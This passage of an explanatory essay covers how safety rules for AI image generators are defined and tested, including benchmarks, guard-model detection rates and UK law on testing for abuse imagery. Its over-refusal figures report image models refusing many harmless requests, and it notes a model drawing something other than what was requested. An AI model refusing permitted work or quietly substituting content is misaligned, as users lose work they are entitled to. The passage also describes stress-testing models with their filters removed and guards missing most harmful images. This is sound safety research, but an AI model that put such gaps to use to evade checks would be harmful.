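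OpenAI could answer that the model cannot distinguish a survivor's account from an abuser's fantasy, because the two may contain nearly the same sentences. That is true, and it is a reason not to make the exception in a public chatbot. It is a weaker reason to refuse a legal charity or a court, whose identity OpenAI could check before giving it access. However, the prohibition is a root rule, so OpenAI would have to change the rule itself to allow such a service, because it could not do so through special instructions to the model.

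## How safety tests change with the location of the harm

A company that writes a rule for its model also has to test whether the model follows it. If the rule concerns only the output, testers can prompt the model and grade the results. A rule about consent is harder to test, because the grader also has to know who is in the picture and whether that person agreed to it. If the rule is meant to protect viewers, the grader needs to know what they will see around the picture and how they will interpret it.

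| Kind of rule | What testers have to record | A comparison that shows whether the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact-based | The finished output | Similar requests for permitted and forbidden content |
| Person-based | The output, who appears in it and whether that person agreed | The same kind of picture with an invented, a consenting and a non-consenting person |
| Audience-based | The output, its caption or label, where it appears and how viewers respond | The same picture with and without a label |

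Testers have to specify whether the person depicted has consented, as Reuters' reporters did when they told Grok that the people in their photographs had not. A fuller test would add matching requests in which the person has consented, with some evidence that the system could check.

### A hundred requests for swimwear

Suppose an image service receives 100 requests to put a person in swimwear. Forty involve an invented person, 30 a real person who has consented, and 30 a real person who has not. Four possible rules would treat these requests differently.

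| Rule | Requests refused | Rightly refused | Wrongly refused | Non-consenting people left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all swimwear | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Refuse only nudity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Check for consent | 34 | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| Label every image as AI-generated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The consent check in this example catches 27 of the 30 requests made without consent (90%) and wrongly flags 7 of the other 70 (10%). Refusing all swimwear would protect three more people but wrongly refuse 63 more requests. A fifth rule, close to the one X announced in January, would refuse swimwear for any real person. If the service could reliably tell real people from invented ones, this rule would correctly refuse all 30 requests made without consent and wrongly refuse 30 others.

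A grader who sees only the finished pictures cannot tell the three groups of people apart. If the grader's standard forbids nudity, all four rules in the table get a perfect score, because none of the pictures contains any. If the standard forbids swimwear, the total ban produces no violations, the consent check produces 66, and the other two rules produce 100 each. The swimwear standard therefore favours the total ban, the bluntest rule, even though 63 of the 66 pictures that passed the consent check wronged nobody.

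The results also depend on the mix of requests. If only 3 of the 100 requests lacked consent, the same check would on average stop 2.7 of them and wrongly refuse 9.7 of the others, so nearly four in five refusals would be mistakes. A company would miss these mistakes if it tested its consent check only on abusive requests.

### Benchmarks that grade the picture alone

Published category lists show that image-only grading is still common. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model, which screens images for unsafe content, and two image collections for training and testing such models. The larger collection has one safe category and nine unsafe ones: hate, violence, sexual content, crime, weapons and substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, disasters and emergencies, and politics. The smaller has 2,863 images and includes categories for alcohol, identity cards, and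 "shocking" and "sexy" pictures. A grader can apply all of these labels without knowing who is in the picture.

Some of the categories date from 2022. Xu and colleagues took some of their prompts from I2P, a collection published that year, whose seven categories are the first seven in OpenAI's old policy for DALL·E 2. They also tested their guard on UnsafeBench, a benchmark that uses all eleven of the policy's categories. Their age matters little for a category like violence, which most companies still restrict in some form, but it matters more for politics, because OpenAI now allows most of what it barred in 2022. A guard trained on the old labels will flag political pictures that the current rules permit, and it will score higher on the benchmark for doing so.

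Graders can judge an image a little better when they also see the prompt. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, observe that an image in a category such as privacy or discrimination may look harmless until someone reads the prompt, so they gave both to the AI models that graded their images. A prompt may show whose name the user typed, but not whether that person agreed to be depicted.

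### What eight people saw in 1,500 images

Image-only grading works well for some harms, and a study from October 2026 helps to show which. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos switched off the external safety filters of five models that anyone can download, then had eight people rate 1,500 images the models generated. A sixth of the images came from ordinary news captions, as a control, and the rest from prompts that asked for one of five kinds of harmful content. At least four people rated each image for each kind of harm, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or extreme.

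The first column of results below counts mild cases as harmful, as the researchers did, and the second leaves them out. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Content requested | Images showing it, including mild cases | Moderate or extreme only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% | 0.85 |
| Sexually explicit content | 47.6% | 38.4% | 0.85 |
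| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% | 0.61 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% | 0.62 |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% | 0.80 |

The raters agreed closely about blood and nudity, which anyone can see. They agreed less about hate and stereotypes, where the harm depends more on what a picture means to the people who see it. They disagreed, for example, about a picture of a rally with British flags, which some viewers would see as an ordinary patriotic crowd and others as a threat to immigrants. A caption might resolve the disagreement. All eight raters were Greek, which probably matters little for gore but could matter a good deal for stereotypes about other nations, because in an audience-based test the raters stand in for the audience.

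Raters also judged how easily each image could pass for a real photograph, and they agreed least on this question, with a kappa of 0.46. Several deepfake laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, depend on almost the same judgement. A court has more time and evidence than a paid rater, but a company that wants to automate such a test will struggle to find reliable labels. Realism also varied between models. Raters thought 30.9% of the harmful images from FLUX.1-dev were clearly realistic, compared with 1.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

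Giakoumoglou and colleagues noticed that some of the sexual images resembled real people and mention the risk of nonconsensual intimate imagery. But they gave the raters no scale for identity or consent, so the 47.6% figure combines images that might wrong a particular person with images that depict no real person. The figure also measures what the models can produce without their filters, which is relevant to software that people run at home but much less so to a hosted product.

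A request for one category of harm can produce images of another. Requests for self-harm produced violent images 71.9% of the time, about twice as often as they produced images that raters classed as self-harm. A tester who looked only for the requested category would have missed much of the harmful output.

The researchers then ran three automated moderation tools on the same images. OpenAI's tool found only 30.4% of the sexual content, but its flags were almost always right. Amazon's Rekognition found 70.7%, though about a third of its flags were wrong. All three did badly on stereotypes. Rekognition found none of them, and Google's ShieldGemma found 31.7%, with nine false alarms for every correct flag. OpenAI's tool found 4.3% of the hateful images. OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no specific category for hateful or stereotyped images, so the researchers counted a flag of any kind.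 The tools did worst on hate and stereotypes, which were also the harms raters agreed on least.

### FVH-Bench: images that help someone do harm

A forged laboratory certificate contains no nudity, blood or slurs, so a benchmark built around those categories will count it as safe. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "functional visual harm" for the risk from what an image enables, not only from what it depicts. Most of that harm occurs through the audience, when viewers believe a forged certificate or follow bad advice in an image.

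The benchmark, published in October 2026, covers ten domains. Four involve direct harm: physical hazards and violence, chemical and biological risks, self-harm and substance misuse, and misleading medical advice. Another four involve deception: financial fraud, forged identities and credentials, cyber and platform abuse, and disinformation. The last two are hate, extremism and targeted harassment, and sexual content and exploitation. Zhu and colleagues also sort images by the way they help to cause harm:

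| Function | One of the paper's examples | What would make a similar image acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling an action | A hospital-style chart that tells people with serious symptoms to wait at home | It only warns against or criticises the behaviour |
| Fabricating evidence | A certificate that passes unsafe water as safe | A clear marking as a specimen, fiction or training material |
| Simulating an interface | A trading app that demands a fee before a withdrawal | It shows ordinary activity, or a clearly marked warning about abuse |
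| Mimicking authority | A hospital poster that recommends a home regimen in place of cancer treatment | The image clearly refutes, mocks or criticises the claim |
| Persuasive packaging | An advertisement for risk-free investment income | It is ordinary promotion, neutral reporting or an effective counter-message |

AI agents drafted 750 requests, and five people independently reviewed those that passed an automated check. The benchmark kept the 669 requests that at least four reviewers accepted. Zhu and colleagues sent these to eleven image generators, including recent models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Three AI models graded each image from 1 to 5 on how fully it carried out the harmful request and how usable it would be for that purpose. On a sample of 300 images, their scores were close to those of human raters.

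The eleven models refused 2.45% of requests on average. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but the images it did produce scored highest for harm. On average, the models scored 4.46 for carrying out the request and about 3.9 for usability. Fabricated evidence was the least usable, at 3.57, and persuasive material the most, at 4.09. In a separate comparison of 100 images with plain-text versions of the same content, human raters thought the images supported the harmful purpose more, especially for fake evidence and fake interfaces. Layout and official-looking details apparently contribute much of what makes a false claim convincing.

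In its own tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April, OpenAI had judged over 99% of attempts safe after filtering. The two results are not directly comparable, since OpenAI used different prompts and graded against its own policies, but they give very different impressions of how safe its image models were.

The researchers also report that the models which follow prompts most faithfully produce the most harmful images, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is to be expected because every prompt in the benchmark asks for something harmful, so a model that follows them will score badly almost by definition. FVH-Bench also includes no harmless requests for certificates or medical charts, so a model that refused every document request would look perfect.

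### Splitting the judgement into conditions

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether guard models could recognise the harmful images. In their own method, an AI model checks three conditions for each of the five functions: that the image contains the relevant kind of content, that the content is substantively harmful, and that the presentation helps it do harm. The model then checks whether the exception applies. An image is unsafe if it meets all three conditions for at least one function and no exception applies. If the first check finds nothing, the model looks again up to twice and verifies anything new it finds.

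The water certificate meets the first condition because it is a record that someone could use as evidence. It meets the second because it marks the water as passing although the printed measurements exceed the printed limits. It meets the third because official-looking validation marks make the false conclusion credible. The exception would apply if the word "specimen" ran across the page in large letters.

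Each guard examined 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same types, such as ordinary documents and interfaces.

| Guard | Harmful images caught | Harmless images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
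| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL with a general safety policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL with separate conditions | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so its flags were practically useless for telling them apart. Llama Guard 4 caught nearly three times as many harmful images when it was also given the prompt, which is good evidence that the image alone lacks information important for judging harm.

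Separate conditions clearly helped, but the comparison favours them. The same people wrote the conditions and designed the benchmark, and they organised both around the same five functions. The method also gets extra chances to change a verdict from safe to unsafe, but not the reverse, which could easily have raised the number of false alarms. It didn't here, but the test used only 200 harmless images, so the true rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, a large service would wrongly block many documents.

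A more serious problem is that the condition for fabricated evidence can miss convincing fakes. To meet it, an image must show visible signs that it is false or misleading, such as conflicting entries or impossible values, or an explicit purpose of forgery. The water certificate shows such signs, but the picture of the mayor with the envelope does not, because nothing in it contradicts anything else. A guard that followed the conditions strictly would pass that picture, along with any forged document whose author got the details right. Without the condition, though, the guard would have to flag genuine certificates too.

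FVH-Bench therefore measures harm to viewers without observing any. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assess apparent support for a harmful purpose, not harm in practice. For instance, they treat a fake record as harmless if it is clearly marked, but experiments on warnings suggest that some people keep relying on material they know is fake. Testing whether the marking works would mean showing people the certificate with and without it and asking whether they would drink the water.

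### Guards that read the policy

Companies change their rules often, and a guard trained on a fixed list of categories has to be retrained each time. SafeVision is meant to avoid this by applying to each image whatever policy the operator puts in its instructions, with a definition of each category and a few written examples. With a guard like this, OpenAI could in principle have dropped its ban on political pictures by deleting a paragraph from the instructions.

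Xu and colleagues tested this on eight categories that they describe as new to the model: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. SafeVision did about as well as two general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better than two specialised guards. One of those guards, LLaVAGuard, got 68.8% of images right on its own dataset but none on two collections that covered hanging and weapons. SafeVision's smaller version had a milder form of the same fault, as it tended to assign new images to the old categories even when its instructions defined different ones.

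Not all eight categories were new, because the training data already had a category for weapons and substance abuse, which must overlap with the guns and cocaine categories. Gambling and cults are better tests. The larger version of the model did best with four written examples and got worse with many more, so an operator can't fix every misunderstanding by adding another example to the policy.

SafeVision was right about 92.0% and 91.3% of images in the two collections its developers built, compared with 83.4% and 75.8% for GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench, which other researchers made, its lead was only about one percentage point. SafeVision took about a third of a second per image, compared with five seconds for GPT-4o, and speed matters to a service that checks every picture before the user sees it.

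A guard that can read a policy may still apply it poorly. In the FVH-Bench tests, Zhu and colleagues gave ShieldGemma 2, Shieldstral and GPT-5.4 the same written policy on all ten domains, and the models caught 5.6%, 44.0% and 62.6% of the harmful images, respectively.

In the swimwear example, SafeVision might do very well at blocking all swimwear, or only nudity, if an operator told it to. But even if it interpreted the rule "block swimwear unless the person has consented" correctly, it could not enforce it from the picture alone, because the picture doesn't show whether the person consented. The service would have to send it more information, such as a record that the account holder had registered the face in the photograph.

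### Measuring wrong refusals

Measuring over-refusal requires harmless requests that look dangerous. OVERT has 4,600 of these in nine categories, along with 1,785 harmful prompts for comparison. One harmless example asks for a video game scene about planning a smuggling route. Cheng and colleagues generated the prompts with a language model and filtered them. People checked a sample by hand and found that more than 92% of the prompts labelled harmless in each category were harmless. The researchers then tested five systems on a smaller selection.

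The category for individuals' privacy is especially useful here because it comes close to changing only whether the person is real. Its harmless prompts include requests for fictional people's private records, such as James Bond's driving record.

| System | Harmless prompts refused, all categories | Harmful prompts refused, all categories | Harmless privacy prompts refused | Harmful privacy prompts refused |
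|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% | 7.5% | 55.0% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 36.0% | 58.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused nearly every prompt about privacy, whether or not anyone's privacy was at stake. If they had tested only harmful prompts, it would have appeared to protect privacy best. The developer version refused fewer harmful prompts but distinguished them from harmless ones much better. FLUX1.1-Pro refused slightly more harmless privacy prompts than harmful ones, probably because its filter checks the finished image for things like nudity and violence, which a page of someone's personal details doesn't contain.

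Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 across systems and categories. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. The results for the two versions of DALL·E 3 suggest that it depends partly on design, because on privacy one version was somewhat less protective than the other but refused far fewer harmless prompts. All these models are now old, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current products.

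The refusal rates are also much higher than ordinary users would have seen. The researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, which makes the test efficient but unrepresentative. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, too, over-refusal was much rarer on prompts that reflected real use than on synthetic ones. A company needs figures from realistic prompts to know how often users get wrong refusals, and figures from selected or synthetic prompts to know which subjects cause them.

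Counting refusals misses cases where a system draws something other than what the user requested, as DALL·E 3 did when it drew white Obamas. Cheng and colleagues tested a milder form of substitution, in which a language model reworded harmless prompts before sending them to the image generator. For prompts about illegal activities, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. A test of over-refusal should therefore also check whether the picture matches the request, including whether it shows the right person.

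Whether a refusal is wrong depends on the policy, so a fixed set of harmless prompts can go out of date just as a list of harms can. Cheng and colleagues show that they can generate a new set for a different rule, such as one that allows pictures based on copyrighted works only if the author is dead. A company could do the same for likenesses, with one set of prompts about people who have consented and another about people who have not.

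### When making the test image is a crime

Testers can use adult volunteers to test a model on swimwear images, because a picture of a consenting adult in a bikini is lawful. In England, the same is broadly true of nude images. A rule about the output alone is the easiest kind to grade, but the rule against CSAM is the hardest to test because no volunteer's consent can make generating it lawful. A tester who prompts a model for CSAM and gets it may have committed a serious crime.

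The UK Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) says that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether an AI system can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or nonconsensual intimate images. As a result, developers cannot find out when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

Parliament's answer is a "technology testing defence", which gives authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. Ministers can authorise particular people or organisations to investigate whether someone has made or adapted a system to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used that way. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The bill at first covered only tools for making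 child abuse images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government widened the defence to allow testing for more kinds of harm, and that it applies across the UK.

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover the scheme's running costs. They can also make breaking the conditions an offence, punishable by at most a fine. That seems light for mishandling such material, though a tester who goes beyond the authorisation would presumably lose the defence and face the ordinary offences. The bigger worry may be that fees and technical conditions, while manageable for a large developer or an established charity, could keep out the university researchers who produce most of the public benchmarks.

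The same Act creates an offence of possessing, adapting or supplying an image generator optimised for child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Investigators need the defence for this offence too, because they have to possess such a model to examine it. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. A tester who examined one of those models would need to record which child it showed as well as whether the image was illegal, because identifying the child could help to protect someone.

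No one can use the scheme yet. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to set up the defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve. In August, the Act's official text still marked the section on child abuse image generators in England and Wales as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

American testers have much less legal protection. The federal offences in cases like Anderegg's contain no general exception for safety testing. The PROTECT Act gives a defence to a possession charge to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement. That helps a person who comes across an image by accident, but not a team that deliberately generates hundreds. *Anderegg* doesn't help either, because it left the production charge in place. Prosecutors might well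 decide not to charge a company that was trying to make its product safer, but its lawyers would be unwise to depend on that.

An American developer can still run some tests without creating the images. It can switch off image generation and record whether the earlier checks refuse a prohibited request. It can check the training data for sexual images of adults, given Thiel's point about what models can combine. It can also freely measure over-refusal, using medical diagrams and clothed pictures of young-looking adults. None of these tests shows whether the output classifier would catch an illegal image that got past the earlier checks.

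A British authorisation would not protect the company's staff from American law. A developer in California might therefore have to leave the full test to a British charity or a British office, and receive a written report instead of the images.
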